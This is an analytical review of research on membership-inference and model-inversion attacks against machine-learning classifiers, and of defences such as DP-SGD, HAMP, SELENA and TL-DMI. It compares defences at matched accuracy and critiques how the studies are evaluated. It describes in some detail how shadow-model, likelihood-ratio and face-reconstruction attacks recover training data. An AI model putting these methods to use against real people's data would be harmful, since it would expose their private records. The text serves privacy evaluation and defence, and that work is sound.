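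That drop in accuracy is for race classification only. Gender classification lost about 2.5 points, and the average error in age grew by 1.25 years. The attacker trained the shadow models without DP-SGD, so the attack learned to recognise members of models trained differently from the target. Huang and colleagues call this a conservative evaluation, but it probably understates the risk, because an attacker who knew about the defence could train shadow models with it. They tested no other defence at the same accuracy, so the result shows that DP-SGD lowered this attack's success, but not that it lost less accuracy than early stopping would have for the same reduction.

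In another experiment, they compared three separate networks with one network that shared most of its layers across the three tasks.

| Task | Performance, separate networks | Performance, shared network | Attack AUC, separate | Attack AUC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.22 years' average error | 7.30 years' average error | 0.789 | 0.778 |
| Gender | 87.5% accuracy | 80.9% accuracy | 0.688 | 0.494 |
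| Race | 75.4% accuracy | 62.5% accuracy | 0.844 | 0.529 |

Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the shared network is safer but less accurate. On the age task, the two designs perform almost equally well, and the attack works almost equally well on both. The shared network looks much safer only on the tasks where it performs much worse.

### One score for privacy and accuracy

Some researchers try to settle such trade-offs by combining privacy and accuracy into a single number. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose a score called MIDPUT. They run six membership attacks with and without the defence and calculate

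MIDPUT = average fall in attack accuracy − fall in the model's test accuracy

They used it to compare five earlier defences with their own, which adds more noise to a model's more confident answers. The table shows three of the five on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model classifies as positive or negative.

| Defence, SST-2 | Test accuracy | Average accuracy of six attacks | MIDPUT |
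|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 54.4% | 0 |
| MemGuard | 86.4% | 52.8% | 0.016 |
| RelaxLoss | 83.9% | 50.6% | 0.014 |
| HAMP | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0.071 |

MemGuard and RelaxLoss have nearly the same score but very different trade-offs. MemGuard doesn't reduce accuracy, but it does nothing against the strongest of the six attacks, which is right 53.6% of the time with or without it. RelaxLoss brings every attack close to chance but lowers accuracy by 2.4 points. A developer might prefer MemGuard for sorting film reviews and RelaxLoss for sorting patients' letters.

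The formula treats one point of test accuracy as worth one point of attack accuracy, and there is no reason why it should be. On SST-2, the attacks start at 54.4% accuracy on average and can't usefully fall below 50%, so the largest possible privacy gain is 4.4 points. A defence that stopped every attack but lowered test accuracy by five points would score below zero, worse than no defence. The score can also rise without any gain in privacy. More than a third of HAMP's 0.071 comes from the model's higher test accuracy.

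HAMP's perfect privacy result is also doubtful, because all six attacks were right exactly 50.00% of the time, which is what an attack scores when it gives the same answer for every record. HAMP replaces the model's confidence values with low ones, so a rule such as "flag the record if confidence is above 90%" flags no records, but an attacker who knew about HAMP would change the rule.

Small errors can also change how the defences rank. On CIFAR-10, Forough and Haddadi give HAMP a MIDPUT of 0.0665, but their own attack and accuracy figures give about 0.0765. The corrected score moves HAMP from third place to second, above SELENA at 0.0732. Forough and Haddadi say that readers should judge security mainly from the results for each attack and treat the overall score as a summary. It is simpler to report accuracy and leakage separately, so that developers can decide how much accuracy to give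 up for less leakage.

### Early stopping as a baseline

Comparing models at equal accuracy reduces the need to judge how much accuracy a given reduction in leakage is worth. Song and Mittal used early stopping to make this comparison and found that it performed about as well as adversarial regularisation, a far more elaborate defence. Early stopping needs little extra work because ordinary training already produces models with a range of accuracies. The developer can attack each copy saved during training and plot leakage against accuracy. Another defence is worth the extra effort only if its model leaks less than the saved copy with the same accuracy.

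*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* uses early stopping for a different purpose, to end training near the highest accuracy. On Purchase100, this took 200 seconds instead of about 1,200 and improved both accuracy and privacy. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC only fell from 60.3% to 60.2%, because the network already classified 99.97% of its training images correctly when it stopped. One early-stopped model is therefore weak evidence of how well early stopping works as a defence. A fair comparison with the DP-SGD model, which has 61% accuracy, would use a copy saved when the network first reached about that accuracy, which the study doesn't include.

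Song and Mittal made their comparison with simple threshold attacks, which they improved by setting a separate cut-off for each class, since a model can be more confident about some classes than others. These attacks still use one cut-off for many records, a weakness that the likelihood-ratio attack removes.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Aerni and colleagues made the most thorough comparison at matched accuracy. They criticise earlier evaluations for averaging over all records, for using weak attacks, and for comparing new defences with DP-SGD models that nobody would deploy. None of the original evaluations of the five defences they studied had a DP-SGD baseline above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own procedure has five steps:

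1. Set a minimum accuracy, in this case 88% on CIFAR-10.
2. Tune each defence's privacy settings for the least leakage that still meets the minimum.
3. Redesign the attack to suit the defence.
4. Measure the attack on records chosen to resemble the most exposed ones.
5. Put DP-SGD through the same steps, even if its epsilon becomes meaningless.

Their attacks build on Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, in which half of the shadow models have trained on the target record. Each shadow model gives the record a score, which rises with the model's confidence in the correct label. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest. The attack then queries the real model, obtains its score s, and calculates

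ratio = (height of the "trained on it" curve at s) / (height of the "not trained on it" curve at s)

A high ratio means that the record was probably in the training data.

In this example with invented numbers, scores have a standard deviation of 1. A photograph of a boat on land averages about 1 on models trained without it and about 5 on models trained with it. If it scores 4 on the real model, that score is about 55 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not. An ordinary photograph of a ship averages 5.8 on models trained without it and 6 on models trained with it. If it scores 6 on the real model, the ratio is only 1.02, so the attacker learns almost nothing. An attack that uses the same cut-off for every photograph would flag the ordinary ship first, because 6 is higher than 4.

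### A defence that exposes one person and still passes

Aerni and colleagues use a deliberately absurd defence to show why a strong attack isn't enough to evaluate privacy. "Name and shame" outputs a single bit, which is 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It exposes that person completely but reveals nothing about anyone else.

Suppose there are 25,000 members, and an attacker can identify the named person with certainty but can only guess about the rest. Over all members, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1/25,000, or 0.004 percentage points. This defence would look nearly perfect in any standard evaluation, and even better with more people in the dataset.

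They then measured how unevenly an ordinary network exposes its training images. They used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, so about 10,000 had seen any given image and 10,000 had not. They kept 64 as shadow models and attacked the rest, which let them calculate a true-positive rate for each image, at a cut-off where the attacker wrongly flagged the image on only 0.1% of the networks that had not seen it.

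For the most exposed image, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of the networks trained on it. The usual calculation, which pools all images, gave a success rate of 4%. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird sitting on a car and an aeroplane without wings.

Training 20,000 networks to test each defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues use canaries. They pick 500 images, give each one a random wrong label, and include each in the training data of a random half of 64 networks. All the networks also train on the other 49,500 images, which keeps them realistic. Each network serves as the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about images the target never saw, so a 0.1% false-positive rate allows only 16 false positives.

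Mislabelled images work well as canaries because nothing else in the data could teach the network the wrong label. A network that gives a high score to "truck" for a photograph of a person has almost certainly memorised that photograph. On undefended networks, the attack's success on these canaries closely matched its success on the single most exposed image. Its success was only 63% on the 500 most exposed real images pooled together, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

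### Adapting the attack to five defences

Aerni and colleagues applied this procedure to four published privacy defences and to self-supervised learning, a training method that some people expect to be private.

RelaxLoss stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. Whenever the error on a batch of examples falls below a set level, training pushes it back up. Mislabelled canaries and the standard likelihood-ratio attack were enough to break this defence.

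HAMP trains the network on uncertain labels, then replaces its confidence values with random ones, keeping only the order of the classes. The likelihood-ratio attack, which relies on confidence, found 2.1% of ordinary members. Aerni and colleagues instead queried 18 slightly shifted or flipped copies of each image and trained a small classifier on which copies the network classified correctly. This nearly tripled the share of ordinary members found.

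SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on their predictions, using for each record only the networks that never saw it. Querying the ensemble about one record provably reveals nothing about whether that record was in the training data, but the proof doesn't cover near-duplicates. If a mislabelled photograph has a near-duplicate, some of the networks used to label the duplicate will have trained on the mislabelled photograph, and they pass the wrong label on to the final network. Aerni and colleagues built canaries from such pairs. Their attack could succeed only when the duplicate was also in the training data, which was half of the time, so its 52.7% success rate was close to the maximum. When they put the duplicates in every network's training data, the rate rose to 99.7%, although they note that this is less realistic.

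Data-free distillation trains a teacher network on the private images and then a student network on synthetic images labelled by the teacher. The attack identified 72.2% of the mislabelled canaries, even though the student never trains on a real image.

Self-supervised learning first trains a network, without labels, to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those outputs. Wrong labels barely affect such a network, so Aerni and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a different image collection, as canaries. Their attack measured how similar the network's outputs were for altered copies of each canary.

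The table puts the methods in order of accuracy. The last two columns show the share of members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Random images, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
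| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

Data-free distillation looks the safest of the five defences on random images but is the second most exposed on canaries. The canary figures for the two kinds of self-supervised learning are for an attacker who has access to the network underneath the classifier. An attacker who can query only the finished classifier does worse.

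These results are lower limits on leakage. HAMP has the lowest canary result of the five defences, but an attack that used the model's confidence values before HAMP scrambled them did more than twice as well as the attack that ignored confidence. A better attack might therefore move HAMP down the ranking.

### DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee

Aerni and colleagues give up the guarantee of a small epsilon because the noise it requires reduces accuracy so much. They argue that the rival defences offer no guarantee either, so it is fair to treat DP-SGD as just another method that might work in practice.

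Their medium-accuracy version of DP-SGD has an epsilon of about 3,600 and their high-accuracy version about 180 million, both too large to rule out any attack. To raise accuracy, they used techniques from recent work, such as averaging gradients over eight altered copies of each image and averaging the network's parameters over time. They attacked these networks with three kinds of canary (mislabelled images, ImageNet photographs and uniform images) and reported the worst result for privacy.

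At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed 2.7% of canaries and HAMP exposed 28.5%, more than ten times as many. This is the strongest result in the comparison because DP-SGD was also slightly more accurate, so lost accuracy can't explain its much lower leakage. Aerni and colleagues also report that every rival defence about as accurate as the 91% version of DP-SGD leaks at least 5.5 times more.

DP-SGD can protect people in practice without a useful guarantee, partly because the guarantee covers a much stronger attacker. The usual calculation of epsilon assumes worst-case data and an attacker who sees every noisy training step, but a real attacker usually sees only the final model. Even with very little noise, DP-SGD also limits how far any one image can move the network at each step, and this limit may matter more than the noise. Aerni and colleagues leave the full explanation as an open question.

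Epsilon is a poor guide to leakage at this scale. From the medium to the high version, epsilon rises about 50,000-fold and leakage rises from 2.7% to 9.5%. From the high to the very high version, epsilon rises only about sixfold, but leakage rises to 63.2%.

### How equal is equal accuracy?

The 5.5 figure compares SELENA at 92.9% accuracy with DP-SGD at 91.1%. That 1.8-point gap matters because DP-SGD's leakage jumps from 9.5% to 63.2% when its accuracy rises by only 0.7 points. Data-free distillation has almost exactly the same accuracy as the very-high-accuracy version of DP-SGD, and its leakage is 72.2%, compared with 63.2% for DP-SGD. SELENA has higher accuracy and lower leakage than that version, as Aerni and colleagues point out in an appendix.

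DP-SGD is clearly better at 88% accuracy but only slightly better than distillation at 91.8%. The table has no DP-SGD entry above 92% because Aerni and colleagues tried to reach that accuracy and could not. They suspect that no method can reach it without exposing some records, since a network may be able to classify rare test images only if it has memorised similar rare training images. When leakage rises this steeply with accuracy, an evaluator should match accuracy to within a few tenths of a point or plot each method's whole curve of leakage against accuracy.

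The tuning was also uneven. Aerni and colleagues searched for new settings for HAMP and RelaxLoss, since HAMP's published range gave poor privacy in their set-up. They kept SELENA's original settings because it was unclear how changing them would affect privacy. SELENA's accuracy was almost five percentage points above the 88% minimum, and a less accurate version might have leaked less.

The amount of computation required helps to explain the shortcuts. Auditing a single setting takes 64 trained networks, and for SELENA each of those requires training 25 smaller networks and a final one, or 1,664 in total. For DP-SGD at 88% accuracy, Aerni and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest epsilon instead of running the attack on every candidate.

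They also used only CIFAR-10, arguing that one standard dataset is enough to expose flaws in earlier evaluations. That is reasonable for showing that a defence fails, but it doesn't show that DP-SGD would also outperform the other defences on hospital records or text. They don't claim that DP-SGD is the best defence in every setting.

Two models with equal overall accuracy can differ in accuracy on particular groups. Suppose two hospital models each diagnose 920 of 1,000 patients correctly. Fifty of the patients have a rare disease, and one model gets 40 of them right while the other gets 10. An accuracy-matched comparison would treat the models as equals. DP-SGD could plausibly do worse on the rare group, because it limits each record's influence and a rare disease has few records. Aerni and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.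 Evaluators could check by matching models on overall accuracy and then reporting accuracy for each class or group.

The comparison also omits early stopping, which would be the obvious defence to test next. Networks usually fit mislabelled images late in training, so a copy saved at 88% accuracy might protect those canaries fairly well without extra computation.

### Do membership tests overstate the risk?

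Jebreel and colleagues doubt that developers should give up any accuracy for this kind of protection. They reviewed 13 membership attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, against four conditions for a realistic threat. The target model must not overfit badly and must be accurate enough to deploy, and the attack must identify training members reliably and need only a reasonable amount of computation. No attack met all four conditions on any dataset.

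Many of the target models were unrealistic. Of the 37 cases where Jebreel and colleagues could measure overfitting, 27 had a gap of more than ten points between training and test accuracy. Of the 50 cases with a known test accuracy, 38 fell more than 5% short of the best available model. Only 16 of the 61 cases had reliable accusations. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation, including the likelihood-ratio attack, which uses 32 to 256 shadow models.

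Jebreel and colleagues also make an argument that applies to every membership attack. If the training data cover a whole population, everybody already knows who is in it. If the data cover only a sample, a record that matches what the attacker knows about the target may belong to someone else who shares those details, so nobody can be certain about the target's unknown attributes. They conclude that the drawbacks of defences such as differential privacy are unwarranted, and note that losing even 1% of accuracy could matter when doctors diagnose rare diseases. They recommend ordinary measures against overfitting instead, along with changes to the data features that would allow disclosure.

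This is a useful corrective to papers that attack badly overfitted models and then recommend defences with serious drawbacks. The argument about samples is weaker when membership itself is the secret. If a model's training data consist only of patients at an addiction clinic, identifying someone's full record as a member reveals that they attended, even if the data don't cover every patient in the country. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership in such a dataset can violate privacy, but they give this case little weight in their conditions.

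Their accuracy condition is also strict. The best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so a model needs about 94.5% to count as competitive. Every model that Aerni and colleagues tested would fall short of that, even the one with no defence. Networks that reach 99.5% typically train first on very large outside image collections, which may not be an option for a developer whose data are all private.

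The cost condition is about whether an outsider could afford the attack, but a developer choosing a defence wants to know how much leakage the strongest test can find before release. The developer has the training data and can train shadow models, so the likelihood-ratio attack is a reasonable audit even if few criminals would pay for it.

The reliability rule is the most useful of the four here because it applies directly to the canary results. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% of accusations to be correct when one candidate in ten is a member. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, an attack must identify at least 17.1% of members to pass this test. Against DP-SGD, the attack fails, identifying 2.7% of canaries at 88% model accuracy and 9.5% at 91%. It passes against all five rival defences, identifying at least 28.5% of canaries each time. The choice of defence therefore matters for the most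 exposed records, even by the critics' own standard for reliable accusations.

Jebreel and colleagues also object that attacks flag different records each time a developer retrains a model. That is a fair criticism of a list of records flagged in one run, but it doesn't apply to the 99.9% figure, which Aerni and colleagues measured across thousands of training runs for the same image. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the attack's ranking of records is still informative, but that the few records at the very top change from run to run, so an auditor shouldn't treat one run's top records as a stable list of exposed people.

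The same paper reports that controlling overfitting or starting from a pretrained model removes much of the attack's advantage without reducing accuracy. On Purchase100, the moderate weight penalty also made the network more accurate and harder to attack, so developers should try such measures before DP-SGD. But the "no defence" network in Aerni and colleagues' table already had a weight penalty and trained on shifted and flipped copies of its images, and the attack still identified every canary. Those measures lower average leakage but may do little for an unusual record. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, which Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer from the critical review also worked on, found that the records still exposed in well-generalised models are often outliers within their class.

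Heavier regularisation might protect those records as well as DP-SGD does at the same accuracy. A developer could test this by adding a dropout network and an early-stopped network to the canary audit, each tuned to 91% accuracy. If either exposed fewer than 9.5% of the canaries, Jebreel and colleagues would have good evidence that DP-SGD's extra computation is unnecessary on that dataset.

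## Rebuilding faces from recognition models: adjusting for accuracy statistically

The warfarin attack ran a dosing model backwards to guess a patient's genes. Model inversion on images does something similar to a face recognition model, which takes a photograph and gives a probability for each person it has learned to recognise. The attacker picks one of these people and searches for a face that the model assigns to them with high probability. Many defences against this attack also make the model less accurate. Aerni and colleagues accounted for this by tuning defences to about the same accuracy. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) instead uses regression to estimate how leakage varies with accuracy and other properties across many models.

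### How the attack works

Researchers mostly test these defences with the attack from *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022). The attacker has the model's parameters and a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. The generator learned from public photographs of other people. The attack has three steps:

1. Generate many random faces and keep those that the model most strongly assigns to the target person.
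2. Adjust the numbers behind each face, a little at a time, to raise that probability.
3. Keep the faces whose probability stays high under small random alterations.

The result is a general likeness of the person rather than a copy of any one photograph. A second network, the evaluator, then classifies each face, and attack success is the share of faces it assigns to the intended person. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020) specifies that the evaluator should not be the network under attack. The search has already adjusted each face to make that network more likely to classify it as the intended person, so its classification would not show whether the face resembles them.

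### Why a worse model gives a worse likeness

The model's probability is the attacker's only guide to what the person looks like. If the model tells people apart well, the probability rises as the face gets closer to the right one. If it mixes people up, the probability can lead the search towards the wrong faces. A defence can therefore lower attack success just by making the model worse. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a defence called RoLSS-SSF cut attack success from 49.7% to 3.9%, but also cut test accuracy from 83.8% to 42.8%.

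Torp and colleagues' results for one large network on FaceScrub, a dataset of photographs of 530 celebrities, show how much a small loss of accuracy matters.

| Model, FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% |
| No defence, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% |
| Trained with 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% |

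MID and BiDO penalise the model for keeping too much information about its input images. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public images and uses the private photographs to adjust only its later layers.

Stopping training early lowered accuracy by four points and attack success by 25 points. Linear interpolation between the two undefended models gives an attack success of about 70% at 92.8% accuracy, so BiDO looks no better than early stopping. MID and TL-DMI look much better. Deleting nearly all the pixels lowers attack success by only four points compared with the early-stopped model, which has almost the same accuracy, although the drop is 29 points compared with the fully trained model.

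Torp and colleagues also trained a network on photographs with shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the training labels and got 0.1% of test photographs right, and the attack failed completely. They conclude that memorisation doesn't drive this kind of leakage. That seems right for inversion, but the shuffled model isn't private, because an attacker who had the shuffled labels could guess that a photograph was in the training set whenever the model's prediction matched its label, and would almost always be right.

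### Regressing leakage on accuracy and robustness

Torp and colleagues suspected that the defences worked by making models fragile. They measured each model's robust accuracy, which is the share of photographs it still gets right after an adversarial change. Such a change alters every pixel by a tiny amount chosen to make the model fail. They used changes of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), all smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

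They then fitted this equation to 18 models:

leakage = β₀ + β₁ × clean accuracy + β₂ × A(0.0025) + β₃ × A(0.0005) + β₄ × A(0.00001) + error

Leakage is attack success, clean accuracy is ordinary test accuracy, and A(x) is robust accuracy after changes of size x. The 18 models were undefended networks and networks defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, across two datasets and two network sizes. On CelebA, the set also included a lighter version of TL-DMI.

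| Coefficient | Clean accuracy alone | All four predictors, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1.759 | −0.011 ± 1.033 |
| Robust accuracy, 0.0025 | | 2.299 ± 1.596 |
| Robust accuracy, 0.0005 | | 0.211 ± 0.234 |
| Robust accuracy, 0.00001 | | 0.795 ± 0.778 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.425 | 0.934 |

Adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in leakage that the equation accounts for. When clean accuracy is the only predictor, each extra point of it goes with about 1.8 more points of leakage. Adding robust accuracy to the equation reduces the estimated effect of clean accuracy to almost zero.

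The undefended FaceScrub network and the TL-DMI one differ by 4.7 points in clean accuracy and 69 points in attack success. Clean accuracy alone would predict a difference of about eight points in attack success. The full equation predicts about 54, nearly all of it from robustness. The undefended network still gets 89.9% of photographs right after changes of 0.0005, but the TL-DMI network gets none.

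Torp and colleagues conclude that these defences work by shifting models towards "non-robust features", patterns that help to identify people but are invisible to humans and can be destroyed by tiny changes. Such patterns are of little use to an attacker trying to reconstruct a face.

The regression can't establish this cause, as they acknowledge, so they also ran an experiment. They trained ten networks and randomly chose five to receive anti-adversarial training, which rewards non-robust features. Attack success was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. Lost accuracy can't explain the difference, because their main network with this training was 93.9% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the early-stopped network with 63.4% attack success. The experiment shows that the training method protects faces from this attack, but not that MID or BiDO works for the same reason, so that part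 of the argument still rests on the regression.

### What regression adds, and where it is weak

An accuracy-matched comparison requires every defence to reach the same accuracy, and some can't. Regression can use models at any accuracy, and every model contributes to the estimate. It can also adjust for two properties at once, such as accuracy and fragility. Matching on accuracy can show that TL-DMI leaks less than an early-stopped network at 91% accuracy, but it can't test whether fragility accounts for the difference.

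The equation has five coefficients but is fitted to only eighteen models. The interval for the clean accuracy coefficient runs from about −1.04 to 1.02, so an extra point of accuracy could still add a full point of leakage. The analysis therefore doesn't show that accuracy has no effect.

The predictors also overlap. For 15 of the 18 models, accuracy after changes of only 0.00001 is within five points of clean accuracy. The regression has to separate the effects of two nearly identical numbers, so a few unusual models can determine how much weight each gets. With a second attack, IF-GMI, the adjusted R² fell to 0.628, and beta regression, a version designed for shares between 0 and 1, gave clean accuracy a significant negative coefficient. Taken literally, this would mean that more accurate models leak less, which is hard to believe.

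The linear fit is also a problem. None of its models kept more than 20% accuracy after changes of 0.0025, so the equation is a guess for more robust models. Torp and colleagues left out defences that disrupt the attacker's search, because they expected the relationship not to hold for them. For three of those defences, clean accuracy alone predicted leakage better than the robustness measures did.

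### Stronger attacks on the same models

All of these regressions assume that measured attack success reflects true leakage. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), a follow-up from October, tested that assumption. The researchers changed the formula that guides the search and made its steps ten times larger. For each model, they reported the best result from the standard attack and two new versions. They tested 13 kinds of model on two datasets and two network designs. On ResNet-152, an adapted attack beat the standard one for 25 of the 26 pairs of model and dataset.

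The table shows some of the FaceScrub results. NegLS makes a model overconfident, Trap-MID plants a decoy pattern for the attack to find, and Mixup trains on blends of two photographs. Adversarial training trains a model to withstand small changes to its input, and the table shows the version trained against the larger changes.

| Model, ResNet-152 | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Best of three attacks | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
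|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial training | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The three defences rank as they did in the earlier regression, with TL-DMI leaking least and BiDO most, but they protect much less. Attack success against NegLS, which originally had one of the best results, rose to 69.2%. Its original evaluation had tried a new formula and larger steps separately, but not together. The follow-up didn't test an early-stopped network, so it can't show whether any of these defences still beats early stopping against the stronger attack. The new settings helped IF-GMI much less, raising its attack success on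 only three of 13 FaceScrub models.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidently Wrong* that changing a model's confidence can change attack success without affecting accuracy, so adjusting for accuracy can't correct for it. They divided a model's internal scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which makes the model more or less confident but never changes its answer. Making defended models less confident raised attack success from 29% to 84%, and making an undefended model more confident lowered it from 90% to 56%. An attacker who has the parameters can rescale the scores too, so protection that comes from high confidence is easy to undo.

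Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, which cut attack success from 85.9% to 10.9% in their tests and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Their Mixup model resisted the standard attack far better than the October study's did, so it may also be less vulnerable to the adapted attacks. But those attacks raised success from 48.8% to 90.6% in the October study, which is a good reason to try them on Zhang's model before relying on it.

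The follow-up also undermines the finding that clean accuracy hardly matters. Smith and colleagues refitted the beta regression to 16 models with the standard attack and evaluator. The coefficient for clean accuracy rose from −0.192 in the first study to 6.422 in the refit. When leakage is near 50%, the new coefficient means about 1.6 more points of leakage for each point of accuracy. The coefficient for robust accuracy at 0.00001 fell from 4.390 to −1.222. The two coefficients add up to 4.2 in the first study and 5.2 in the refit, as one would expect if the regression can't separate the effects of these predictors.

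### Who decides whether the face is right?

The last column of the table gives scores for the same images as the standard attack column, but from an adversarially trained evaluator. With this evaluator, measured leakage rises from 0.430 to 0.901 for the adversarially trained model and falls from 0.823 to 0.463 for the undefended model. Adversarial training therefore appears to halve leakage in the standard attack column and double it in the last column. Measured with a third network, FaceNet, the reconstructions from the two models are nearly the same distance from the real photographs.

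Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as the truth, but they find that robustness predicts leakage better with the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator. The original equation had a pseudo-R² (the beta regression's counterpart of R²) of only 0.317 on 32 models outside the fit. Refitting raised this to 0.598, and making both changes raised it to 0.740. They take this as evidence that the link between privacy and robustness is general. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of evaluator, though, because an adversarially trained evaluator probably responds to the same patterns as adversarially trained models.

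In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that the evaluator and the model under attack can both identify an image as a person it doesn't resemble, because they usually learn the same task from the same private photographs. The researchers asked Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. For a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, attack success was 86.8% when judged by the standard evaluator and 30.3% when judged by Gemini.

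Gemini also makes mistakes. It accepted 93.8% of genuine pairs and 4.4% of pairs showing different people, and it may reject artificial faces more readily than real photographs. But some of the gaps between Gemini and the standard evaluator are too large for that to explain. When the generator was trained on faces in works of art, the success rate was 72.5% under the standard evaluator and 1.6% under Gemini, which is below Gemini's false-match rate.

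### A baseline that never sees the model

In attribute inference, an attacker without access to the model can often do well by guessing the most common value, but there is no similarly easy guess for a face. An attacker who knows only that the target is person 37 of 530 could submit any realistic face, and the evaluator would identify it as the target about 0.2% of the time if its answers were spread evenly across the 530 people. Ho and colleagues measured something close to this by assigning random FaceScrub identities to random real faces. One evaluator matched 0.94% of the faces to their assigned identities, and another matched 0.22%.

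The baseline is much higher if the attacker knows the target's name. The targets are celebrities, so a web search would find real photographs of them, and the standard evaluator in the October study correctly identifies 96.9% of real test photographs. That is higher than the success rate of nearly every attack in the table. For a private person with no photographs online, the baseline would again be close to zero.

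Neither Torp and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues include a model-blind baseline. The closest substitute is the network trained on shuffled names, whose reconstructions were 1.249 from the real faces on FaceNet's scale, compared with 0.768 for the undefended network. Reconstructions from the NegLS network were almost as far from the real faces under the standard attack, at 1.217, but the adapted attack reduced that distance to 0.796.
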